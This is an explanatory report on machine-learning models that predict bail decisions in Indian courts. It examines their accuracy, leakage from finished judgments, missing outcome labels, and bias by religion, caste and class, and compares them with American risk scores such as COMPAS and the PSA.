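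The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4, which means they took a general model and trained it further on one task, reading the facts and arguments of a case and producing the outcome, the conditions and the reasons. They used about 120,000 cases for training and set aside two groups of about 15,000 each, one for adjusting the model and one for testing it. They trained one version on the case details alone and another on the case details and the text of the relevant laws.

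The researchers tested each version with and without retrieval. With retrieval, a program looks up the sections of law that apply to the case and adds their text to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training for them. The table shows how often each setup's predictions matched the judge's decisions.

| Version of Phi-4 | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47% | 33% |
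| Fine-tuned on case details | 65% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on case details and statutes | 79% | 73% |

Retrieval raised accuracy only for the version trained on case details alone. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the original model handled the long legal text poorly, and that the text interfered with what the best version had already learned. The retrieved laws included the Indian Penal Code and the CrPC, both since replaced, so anyone using the system today would have to update it.

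The table lacks the most useful comparison, which is with a program that uses only the type of application. In the full dataset, judges granted 76.7 per cent of regular bail applications and 72.9 per cent of anticipatory ones. In the few cases where someone asked the court to cancel bail, judges left it in place 60.7 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted the most common outcome for each type would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Only one of the six setups is more accurate than that, by less than five percentage points.

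The comparison is rough because it isn't clear which cases the scores come from. The researchers set aside 15,043 cases for testing, but the paper also describes a "gold-standard" test set of 100. They balanced those 100 across the three types of application, so always giving the most common answer might score nearer 70 per cent. The best model's 79 per cent would then look better, but with only 100 cases it would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

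The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it predicts an outcome with what share of the cases with that outcome it finds. The most accurate version scored only 0.55 out of 1. This figure appears to be an average across the possible outcomes, so the model was probably much weaker on the less common ones. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of bail grants may have skewed both the training and the results.

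### How good are the written reasons?

The system also writes reasons for its predictions. Three legal experts read the 100 test cases and wrote out the facts, the outcome and a rationale for each, as a reference for judging the model's answers. The paper does not report what the experts thought of the model's reasons.

Instead, the researchers measured how closely the model's wording matched the reference text. On one common measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the most accurate version scored 0.47 and the original model 0.15. Fine-tuning clearly taught the model to write more like a judge. But two sentences can match almost perfectly and support opposite decisions, such as "the accused is likely to abscond" and "the accused is not likely to abscond". The paper also describes using another language model to grade the reasons for accuracy, completeness and clarity, but those grades are not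 in its main results table.

On the project's web page, *Indian Bail Prediction System (IBPS)*, Patel, Raj and colleagues explain that they force the model to answer 1 for bail or 0 for refusal and use the probability of that answer as a confidence score. The model generates its reasons as further text, so even convincing reasons may not describe what led to the 1 or the 0. A confidence score of 90 is meaningful only if about 90 of every 100 predictions with that score turn out to be right, and neither account reports testing this.

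The team has built a chatbot that gives lawyers, judges and petitioners a predicted decision, a confidence score and reasons. Users can upload a case document or answer questions. According to the web page, the language model was trained on 15,000 cases, an eighth of the number in the paper, so the paper's scores may not apply to the chatbot. A petitioner's description of their own case would also be very different from the judges' summaries the model was trained on.

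### The earlier Hindi corpus

Three years earlier, Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *HLDC*, tried to predict bail decisions in the district courts. Their Hindi Legal Documents Corpus contains 912,568 documents from cases filed in Uttar Pradesh between May 2019 and May 2021. They converted the scanned pages to text and replaced people's names and locations with tags. They also removed judges' names, because earlier work had found that outcomes correlate with who the judge is.

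Nearly a third of the documents concerned bail. The researchers wrote rules to divide each into the facts and arguments, the judge's summary, and the result, so that a model could predict the result from the facts and arguments. The rules worked on 176,849 documents, fewer than half of those about bail. Judges had granted bail in about 62 per cent of these 176,849.

The best models were right 82 per cent of the time when trained on orders from the same districts. That is 20 percentage points better than always answering "granted", a much bigger improvement than IBPS achieved. On 17 districts that were new to the models, the best score fell to about 79 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues think local vocabulary partly explains the drop, since some words in the orders are common only in certain parts of the state.

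The corpus became a standard resource. Exploration Lab's *Bail Prediction (BAIL)* presents the task as a benchmark, with published scores for other researchers to beat. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (2023) reports 93 per cent accuracy, but only on data from 20 of the state's 71 districts, so the result is not directly comparable with the original scores. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023) uses the corpus to look for religious bias, *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) uses it to audit bail models that also take a photograph of a face as input, and *Figurative Justice* (2026) uses it to find metaphors in Hindi judgments.

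### Clues in the finished judgment

A lawyer would want a prediction before the hearing, but both Indian projects used text that judges wrote after deciding. A judge who has decided to refuse bail may describe the crime at length and give the defence a single line. The IBPS method adds another risk, that Phi-4's summary of the "facts" repeated the judge's slant or introduced a slant of its own, since the model processed the entire judgment, including the result.

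Researchers call this problem leakage. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues measured it in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They used summaries of the facts written by a language model that had been told to leave out the result. Human reviewers still found clues to the result in 26 per cent of the claims in the test set.

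The researchers then listed 5,000 three-word phrases from the text and used a language model to pick out 200 that might reveal who had won, such as "respondents failed to". A simple statistical model given only those 200 phrases predicted the results better than law PhD students who had read the full summaries. Its accuracy must have come largely from differences in how judges write about winners and losers, since the phrases contain very little about the disputes themselves.

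When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and trained a new model, it scored only slightly lower. They conclude that finished judgments contain useful information besides the leaks. They may be right, but the list of phrases was imperfect. When a law professor checked a sample of 30, the professor and the language model agreed on only 53 per cent of them. Other clues probably stayed in the text, and the text still lacked any facts that the judge had left out.

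A better test would use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model's performance dropped. Part of the drop may be because early documents don't always contain everything the judges later hear. Neither Indian project reports testing its model on bail applications as lawyers filed them, so nobody knows how close the models would come to 79 or 82 per cent on those.

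### Learning what judges did

Even without leakage, a model that predicted every order correctly would have learned to do what judges do, including when they are wrong. In their study of Delhi bail orders, Surendranath and Andrew found that many judges who granted bail in rape cases relied on the complainant's character or on a delay in reporting the crime. Some reasoned that an educated woman "should have known better". A model trained on those orders could learn to predict bail more often when the complainant is educated, and doing so would raise its accuracy score.

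A model also can't learn much from these orders about whether someone will come back to court, because they contain little relevant information, such as details of the person's home, family and work. Judges mentioned personal circumstances in only 14 per cent of the orders granting bail for theft and 9 per cent of those granting it for rape. They wrote that the accused would not abscond, tamper with evidence or misuse their liberty in fewer than 1 per cent of these theft orders and 4 per cent of these rape orders.

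In one case that the model in the Hindi study got wrong, the accused had been granted bail and then repeatedly failed to appear, so the judge reversed the decision. Although the order recorded this conduct, the model predicted that bail would be granted, because everything else in the facts and arguments supported granting it.

A model's predictions also depend on which courts' orders it was trained on. In the IBPS data, people aged 65 or over got bail 84 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those aged 18 to 30. People with a criminal record got bail 51 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those without one. Chhabra found different patterns in Rajasthan's district courts, where older applicants did badly and a record made little difference. The samples differ in many ways, and most IBPS judgments gave no age. Still, a model trained on one set of courts could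 easily mislead lawyers in another.

Differences between judges also limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of identical cases, and one grants bail in 80 per cent of them while the other grants it in 40 per cent. A model that isn't given the judge's name can do no better than predict "granted" every time, which would be right in 60 per cent of cases. Adding the name would raise its accuracy to 70 per cent, but only by identifying the stricter judge. Low accuracy can therefore result from inconsistency between judges as well as from a bad model.

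### What would have happened to the people refused bail?

A developer could instead build a risk score from records of how people behaved after release. Even good records have a gap, because people who stay in jail have no chance to flee. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studies ways to fill that gap. A "label" is the answer a model learns from, in this case whether the person appeared in court. The label is indeterminate when detention made the person appear, because nobody can know whether they would have appeared if released.

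Suppose 100 people apply for bail, of whom 60 have a fixed address and 40 do not. The judge releases 40 of those with an address, and 2 of them fail to return to court. The judge also releases 10 of those without one, and 3 fail to return. In total, 5 of the 50 people released fail to return. The other 50 stay in jail and the police bring them all to court, so a developer has to assume something about whether they would have returned if released. The table applies the paper's five methods to these made-up numbers.

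| Method | Treatment of the 50 people refused bail | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded labels | All count as having appeared | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Detention as failure | All count as people who would have failed to appear | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Observed only | Left out | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Weighting | Left out, but similar people who were released count for more | 15% |
| Nearest neighbour | Each gets a label based on similar people who were released | about 15% |

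The weighting method counts each released person with an address as 1.5 applicants, because the judge released 40 of the 60 applicants in that group. It counts each released person without an address as four. The 2 failures in the first group therefore count as 3, and the 3 failures in the second count as 12, for a total of 15 out of 100. The nearest-neighbour method assumes that the refused applicants would have failed to return at the same rate as similar people who were released. This adds about 10 failures to the 5 that happened, which also gives about 15.

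The last two methods, though they sound the most reasonable, assume that the data include everything that influenced the judge. Perhaps the judge released those 10 people without an address because each had a relative in court who was ready to stand surety. If the data don't mention the relatives, both methods will probably underestimate how many of the others would have fled. The true number could be anywhere from 5 to 55, and collecting more bail orders would not narrow the range.

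Steging and Zbiegień tried all five methods on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01 per cent of the cases in which a judge had denied bail ended in a failure to appear, usually because of an extreme event such as an escape or death. The researchers also treated the label as indeterminate when a judge had set bail that the defendant had not paid in full. India has a similar group of prisoners, who have a bail order but no surety.

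The researchers trained three common types of model with each method and compared the predictions. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, except that weighting gave almost the same results as leaving the detained people out. The method also affected which facts the models relied on most. Twenty-one facts ranked in the top 15 under at least one method, but only nine did under all five. The main offence and the type of lawyer were always in the top three.

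Even among the people judges had released, whose behaviour was known, none of the models predicted well who would return to court. They scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The argument over how to fill in the missing outcomes for people who were not released is therefore about models that predicted only slightly better than chance.

The choice of method also has legal consequences. Keeping the recorded labels can lead a model to rate the people judges thought most likely to flee as reliable, because they all appeared in court under guard. If detention is treated as failure instead, every past refusal counts as evidence that similar people are dangerous, which leads to more refusals, which then become training data. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that these two methods could still be useful as lower and upper bounds. They also point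 out that an accused person can't easily challenge an invented label, because no one can prove what that person would have done.

IBPS and the Hindi models avoid the problem of missing labels by predicting the judge's decision, which is known for every order. With the 100 applicants above, a perfect model of the judge would get all 100 decisions right, but it would not show which of the 50 people in jail would have come back. A Magistrate could mistake "refused, 85 per cent confidence" for a prediction that the accused is likely to flee. That would unintentionally treat detention as failure.

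### What could outcome prediction still do?

The most promising use of a bail prediction model is to look for inconsistent decisions after judges have made them. A High Court or a research group could run the model over a year of orders and list the refusals where it had predicted bail with high confidence. Someone would then read those orders and decide whether anything had gone wrong. The model would not affect anyone's hearing, and a wrongly flagged order would take up a few minutes of the reader's time.

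The list would have to be short to be useful. At 82 per cent accuracy, a model's prediction differs from the judge's decision in nearly one order in five, or about 6,400 of the 35,400 in the Hindi test set. But most of the Hindi model's mistakes had scores near the middle of the scale, so keeping only cases with scores far from the middle would take most of these mistakes off the list.

Some of the orders left on the list would be correct. The Hindi study describes two drug cases with different outcomes although the quantities seized differed only slightly. Both outcomes could be correct if the larger amount crossed the threshold for a commercial quantity, above which courts refuse bail by default. A model trained only on past orders may not have learned where that threshold is.

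Leakage causes trouble here too, because a model that picks up on the judge's wording will "predict" even a very strange refusal correctly and never flag it. The model also can only compare judges with one another. If most judges in a district refuse bail for a bad reason, it will flag the few who don't.

Legal-aid lawyers might also use predictions to decide which cases to take first. A lawyer with 200 clients in jail could start with those who have a good chance of bail and haven't applied. This could get some people out quickly, but it could steer help away from those who need it most. Suppose one prisoner has a 90 per cent chance of bail with or without a lawyer, and another has a 30 per cent chance alone and 60 per cent with help. The lawyer's time would do more for the second prisoner, but a model that ranks people by their chance of bail would put the first one ahead.

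To find the second prisoner, a model would have to estimate how much difference a lawyer makes, which neither Indian project tries to do. The difference may be large, since the 2020 Karnataka study that Surendranath and Andrew cite also found that having a lawyer who filed a bail application strongly influenced the result. A list of prisoners with no bail application on file might therefore help more than a prediction, and rule-based software could produce it.

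Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan argue in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) that lawyers and courts should decide what to use AI for based on tests that reflect real use. To test a legal-aid tool this way, a legal services authority would give the model new bail applications exactly as lawyers file them, save its predictions before the hearings, and compare them with the judges' orders afterwards. With a few hundred cases, it could learn whether the model does better than always guessing "granted", and better than the authority's own lawyers.

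## Would a bail model treat religions, castes and classes equally?

Nobody knows yet whether a bail model would treat castes or classes equally, because there seems to be no published audit of an Indian bail model that tests either. A small 2023 study found that a model's predictions changed when researchers swapped Hindu and Muslim names. Research on India's judges has found that, on average, they barely favour defendants of their own religion or gender, but the largest study left out bail decisions.

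### Equal rates and equal treatment

A model satisfies *demographic parity* if it makes a favourable prediction equally often for each group. For religion and bail, that means:

P(bail predicted | Hindu) = P(bail predicted | Muslim)

Suppose a model predicts bail for 68 of 100 Hindu applicants and 50 of 100 Muslim applicants. The gap is 18 percentage points, or 0.18, whereas parity would be a gap of zero.

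If a model predicts bail more often for Hindus than for Muslims, that doesn't prove that it reacts to religion. Suppose it predicts bail in 80 per cent of theft cases and 20 per cent of drug cases, regardless of the applicant's religion. If 80 of 100 Hindu applicants are accused of theft and 20 of drug offences, it will predict bail for 64 + 4 = 68 of them. If 100 Muslim applicants are split evenly between the two charges, it will predict bail for 40 + 10 = 50. The gap is 18 points, although the model treats Hindus and Muslims facing the same charge identically. Equal rates wouldn't prove that the model is any good either, since predicting by coin toss would also give both groups about the same rate.

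A more direct test is to change only the person's name or stated religion and see whether the prediction changes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list six definitions of fairness. Some of these can conflict, as the American dispute over the COMPAS risk score showed.

### Swapping names in Hindi bail cases

*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* uses 10,000 cases from the Hindi corpus of Uttar Pradesh court documents. Software reduced each case to five keywords and two crime categories. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, was then trained to predict bail from these seven features.

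To test it, they picked cases whose keywords included a Hindu or Muslim name, swapped it for a name from the other community, and compared the predicted chances of refusal. The overall gap was 23.7 percentage points.

| Type of crime | Gap in predicted refusal |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

These gaps are large partly because the model had little other information. It used seven features, one of which was a name, whereas the facts and arguments in these cases averaged about 345 words and punctuation marks. The features were also crude. In one example, the keywords included "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals", and the software categorised the case as murder and riot.

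The overall figure doesn't show which community the model favoured. In 11 murder cases where the model had predicted refusal, inserting Hindu names changed the prediction to bail 69 times and inserting Muslim names did so 53 times, which looks like a bias against Muslims. In three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to refusal 22 times and Muslim names 13 times, which looks like a bias against Hindus. The researchers report the number of changes but not the rate, so Hindu names could have caused more changes in both directions simply because the researchers tried more of them.

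Judges granted bail in 36 per cent of the sampled cases, but in about 62 per cent of the bail cases in the full corpus. A random sample of 10,000 should be much closer to the full corpus. The 36 per cent is close to the share of cases in the full corpus where bail was refused, about 38 per cent, so someone may have swapped the labels for "granted" and "refused". If so, the gaps would stay the same size but reverse direction.

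The researchers say that their results don't show bias in the judiciary. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the model had more Hindu cases to learn from. Kapoor and colleagues had replaced people's names with tags when they built the corpus, so the remaining names were presumably ones their software missed. Some of those names may have belonged to victims or witnesses. The study shows that a simple model can learn to associate religion with bail, but it didn't measure the effect in other states or in the much more capable models that researchers use now.

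### Tests of language models since 2023

In *InSaAF*, an overlapping team (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024) gave two of Meta's LLaMA language models a section of the Indian Penal Code and a short account of what someone had done, and asked whether the law applied. They repeated each question with the person's region, religion, caste or gender changed. In one example, the answer differed between a Christian and a Hindu.

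The study scored fairness as the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer for every identity. A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect fairness score, so the study combined fairness with accuracy. Fine-tuning on legal examples raised the combined score. The fairness score also depends on the number of identities. If a model gives a stray answer 1 per cent of the time, it will be consistent on 98 per cent of questions across two genders, but on only about 72 per cent across the study's 32 regional identities.

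*FairI Tales* (2025) tested language models on Indian stereotypes more generally. The models were consistently biased against Dalits, whose castes were once treated as untouchable, and in favour of Brahmins, who are at the top of the traditional hierarchy. They were also biased against people from Bihar and Jharkhand. Neither study tested bail predictions, but developers build bail predictors by fine-tuning general language models like these, so the biases could carry over.

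### Adding a photograph

The October 2025 audit *Judging by Appearances?* tested bail predictions by four models that take both text and pictures. The researchers translated cases from the Hindi corpus into English and paired each with police photographs of prisoners from Illinois. The people in the photographs had nothing to do with the cases, so the researchers could show a model the same facts with the face of a white man, a Black man, a white woman or a Black woman.

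They then tried to improve the models. The method that worked best overall combined fine-tuning on past cases, labels for the type of offence, and retrieval of the three most similar past cases. The table shows results before and after. The group columns show how often the judge had refused bail when the model predicted a refusal.

| Model | Overall accuracy | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
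|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42% → 68% | 38% → 56% | 38% → 55% | 38% → 55% | 38% → 55% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48% → 76% | 40% → 68% | 40% → 69% | 41% → 70% | 41% → 69% |
| Idefics3 | 47% → 73% | 40% → 62% | 39% → 63% | 40% → 63% | 40% → 65% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58% → 69% | 44% → 56% | 45% → 56% | 46% → 58% | 45% → 58% |

The differences between groups are small, and the researchers found none that were statistically significant. But the original models performed poorly for every group. The error rates imply that judges granted bail in about 63 per cent of the test cases, so always predicting "granted" would have been more accurate than any of the four models. Picking cases at random and labelling them refusals would have been right about 37 per cent of the time, and three of the models were only slightly more accurate when they predicted refusal. About 68 per cent of the models' wrong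 predictions of refusal had high confidence scores.

The improved models beat the "always granted" rule by 5 to 13 percentage points. They treated faces equally partly because the researchers hid the photographs during fine-tuning so that the models would learn only from the text. The audit can't show how the models would treat Indian religions or castes, because it used American racial categories and the case texts had tags in place of names.

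### Do human judges favour their own group?

A biased model might still be an improvement if judges are more biased. The largest Indian study of bias among judges, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), uses records of more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. A program trained to infer gender and religion from names did so with about 97 per cent accuracy.

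The researchers relied on how courts assign cases. The police station and the charge determine the courtroom, and judges rotate between courtrooms, so defendants have little control over who hears their case. They could therefore compare people who faced the same charge in the same court and month but had judges of different religions or genders.

Defendants were no more likely to be acquitted when the judge shared their religion or gender. The data rule out an average advantage of more than 0.6 percentage points, while similar studies in other countries have often found advantages of 5 to 20 points. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title, with the same near-zero results.

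The study can detect favouritism that depends on the judge's identity, but not a prejudice that all judges share. Suppose that, in equally strong cases, Muslim and non-Muslim judges alike acquit 18 per cent of non-Muslim defendants and 15 per cent of Muslim defendants. In-group bias would be zero, because a Muslim defendant is no more likely to be acquitted by a Muslim judge, even though every judge treats Muslims more harshly.

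The study by Ash and colleagues also can't rule out bias in policing, charging or sentencing. Relative to their share of the population, Muslims were 37 per cent more likely to be charged with robbery and 5 per cent less likely to be charged with murder. The data can't show whether these differences reflect policing or offending. Most importantly for bail, they dropped all bail decisions and measured acquittals instead.

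An average bias of zero can also hide judges who are biased in opposite directions. In *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, Yoresh and Zou (2026) used the same 5 million cases to estimate how much each judge favours defendants of their own religion, then ranked the judges from least to most biased. Within the same court, moving from a judge a quarter of the way up the ranking to one three-quarters of the way up raises a same-religion defendant's relative chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, which is 45 per cent of the average acquittal rate.

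Experience seems to explain some of this variation. Judges posted near Hindu-Muslim riots in their first five years of service later acquitted people of their own religion 17.5 per cent more often. Those who had worked alongside colleagues of another religion in those years showed no such effect.

Bharti and Roy, in *The early origins of judicial stringency in bail decisions*, found that judges exposed to communal violence before about the age of six were 16 per cent more likely to deny bail than the average judge. This finding is about strictness and doesn't show that those judges treated one religion worse. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Two Papers on Judicial Bias in India* points out that the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the work of Ash and colleagues, who studied a different decision.

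A bail model trained on many judges' orders would learn something close to their average. If some judges favour Hindus and others favour Muslims, much of that bias would cancel out, and the model could be fairer than many of the judges it learned from. But it would still learn a prejudice that most judges share.

### How caste gets into the model

A developer can leave caste out of the data, but other facts can still reveal it. Darapaneni and colleagues list surname, postal code, college, occupation and social network as proxies for caste. Language can also be a proxy. A witness statement in Santali, for example, suggests that the people involved belong to a Scheduled Tribe.

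Suppose judges in one town have granted bail to 50 per cent of Scheduled Caste applicants and 70 per cent of others facing the same charges. The town has two neighbourhoods with equal numbers of applicants. In the first, 80 per cent are from Scheduled Castes, and in the second, 20 per cent are. A model that sees only the address will learn these rates:

- first neighbourhood: (0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 70) = 54 per cent
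- second neighbourhood: (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 70) = 66 per cent

The model's average prediction will be 56.4 per cent for Scheduled Caste applicants and 63.6 per cent for others. This 7.2-point gap is more than a third of the original 20-point gap, even though the model's data did not include caste. Adding surnames and occupations could lead it to reproduce more of the gap.

Language models may not need court data to learn the connection between names and caste. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked several models to sort Indian names into four official caste categories. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On land records from Bihar, the best model was right 74 per cent of the time and correctly identified 97 per cent of the Scheduled Caste owners. On village heads in Rajasthan, whose names are less revealing, it was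 right 57 per cent of the time overall and 48 per cent of the time for Scheduled Castes.

Class also has proxies, such as the type of lawyer a defendant has. Steging and Zbiegień's Pennsylvania models relied heavily on this. A defendant with a state-funded lawyer is usually poor, so a model can penalise poor defendants without any data on income.

Leaving caste out of a model may not be a legal defence either. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a government policy can discriminate unconstitutionally through its effects on women, even without proof of intent, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). That case was not about caste or AI, and Darapaneni and colleagues say no Indian court has yet applied the constitutional ban on caste discrimination to a model. The Draft Regulations also contain an anti-discrimination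 clause.

### Why an audit for caste is hard

An auditor needs to know each applicant's caste to compare a model's results by caste. Darapaneni and colleagues say that no AI system in use in India has performance data broken down by caste. The 13 variables that Srivastava and colleagues list for their research dataset of High Court bail cases do not include religion, caste or income. Collecting caste data for an audit would be risky because someone could misuse the records.

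Inferring caste from surnames works only for some people. In *Caste Aside?*, Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied about a million Patna High Court judgments and found that most participants had names that don't reveal caste. Many people in Bihar use a neutral surname such as Kumar in official settings and a traditional one at home, especially in vulnerable communities. An audit based on surnames would therefore miss many of the people it was meant to protect. If it counted them in the comparison group, it would also understate any real gap.

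Small groups are also hard to audit. An auditor needs roughly 1,300 applicants in each group to detect a 5-point gap in bail predictions reliably. Only 20 of the 500 applicants in Chhabra's Rajasthan sample were women. At that rate, it would take about 32,500 orders to find 1,300 women, and far more to find 1,300 Dalit women. Dalit women would still need a separate test, because a model could pass the tests for caste and gender and still treat them badly.

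Even with perfect records, comparing error rates could mislead. If judges refuse bail too often to one caste, an outcome predictor that copies them perfectly will have an error rate of zero for every caste. With a risk score, the missing outcomes of people in jail could distort the comparison if judges jail more people from one caste.

### Is a model easier to test than a judge?

A model is easier to test for bias than a judge in one important way. An auditor can give it the same bail application a thousand times and change only the surname. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend this kind of test because it doesn't require knowing anyone's real caste. It also needs far fewer cases than a comparison between groups, since each application serves as its own control. The test wouldn't work on a sitting judge, who would recognise the repeated application. Ash and colleagues needed millions of cases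 and a helpful feature of court procedure to measure one kind of bias, and they couldn't test caste directly. They could only check whether judges favoured people who shared their surname, and found an advantage of about 3 points when the surname was rare and none when it was common.

A model can also be easier to correct than a judge. Developers can retrain it and run the same test again, as Tripathi and colleagues did, but a judge who learns of their own bias may be unable to stop acting on it.

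But a surname test can miss most of the problem. The model in the two-neighbourhood example would pass because it doesn't use surnames. The auditor would also have to change the address, and perhaps the occupation and schooling, to measure how much each affects the prediction. People would then have to decide which of those differences a court may legitimately consider. A steady job, for example, might be a fair reason to expect someone to return to court, even if caste affects who gets one.

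The advantage also depends on access, because an outside auditor can test a model only if its owner allows enough queries, and has to test it again after every update. Missing a bias in a model could also do more harm than missing one in a judge. A prejudiced judge affects one courtroom at a time, and the accused can apply to a higher court, but a High Court that adopted a biased model could spread the same error to every court in the state.

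## What happened where judges were given risk scores?

Risk scores have usually changed American judges' decisions only a little, and a randomised trial in Wisconsin found no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. India has had no field trial of bail scores, so the evidence comes mainly from the United States. Judges in dozens of places there see a score soon after an arrest and usually choose between releasing the person on a promise to return and demanding cash bail, money the person must deposit with the court to get out.

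### A public checklist and a trade secret

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can be calculated by hand. It uses the accused person's age and eight facts about their charges and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Each fact carries a set number of points, which the developers estimated from past cases and rounded. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. The judge's copy lists the nine facts, so a lawyer can check them.

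COMPAS is a commercial product from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which publishes little about how it calculates the scores. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms, reports more than 130 undisclosed variables. Yet researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found that it behaves much like a weighted sum, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). COMPAS therefore differs from the PSA mainly in its secrecy, and may be no more sophisticated.

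Neither tool is very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including these two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose we pick one released person who got into trouble and one who didn't. A tool that scores 0.7 will rank the first as riskier about 70 per cent of the time.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

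In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked whether more than 7,000 people had been charged with new crimes within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were charged, it had rated 28.0 per cent of Black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

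Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. In its view, a score is fair if it indicates the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and COMPAS came close. Of the people COMPAS rated medium or high risk, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' numbers were correct. Several researchers soon proved that an imperfect score can't pass both tests when one group reoffends more often than the other. The table uses invented numbers to show why. The score is *calibrated*, meaning that each rating carries the same risk in both groups. In each group, 60 per cent of people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those rated low risk.

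| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 50 | 25 |
| People rated low risk | 50 | 75 |
| People who reoffend | 30 + 10 = 40 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Rated high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating, although the rating means the same thing in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the problem as a formula:

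false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never raises a false alarm. A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each race, but then "high risk" would mean something different for each.

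The formula assumes p is correct, but it may be wrong. Most studies count new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police look. If the police arrest one community more often for the same behaviour, a calibrated score will rate its members as riskier. Missed court dates are a better measure, because the court records them itself.

### State v. Loomis

Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on whether judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. The report prepared for his sentencing contained COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison.

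Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process. He couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret. The score described how a group of similar people had behaved, so he said the judge had not sentenced him as an individual. He also objected to the tool's use of gender.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

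- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors
- the scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its developers did not design it for sentencing

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust a score, but no way to estimate how wrong it might be. The PSA avoids the complaint about secrecy because its points are public, but Loomis's complaint about group data still applies to it, as it does to any statistical score.

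### The New York simulation

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which estimated what would happen if New York City's judges followed a machine learning model. The researchers trained the model on arrests from 2008 to 2013, mainly to predict who would miss court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the researchers could partly get around this because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges had released many people whom stricter ones would have jailed.

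In the simulation, the model could cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities.

The potential gains were large because the judges ranked risk badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that they released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. The judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people on serious ones. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency. Predictions of judges' decisions can therefore contain some information about risk, at least where judges are supposed to decide on risk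 alone.

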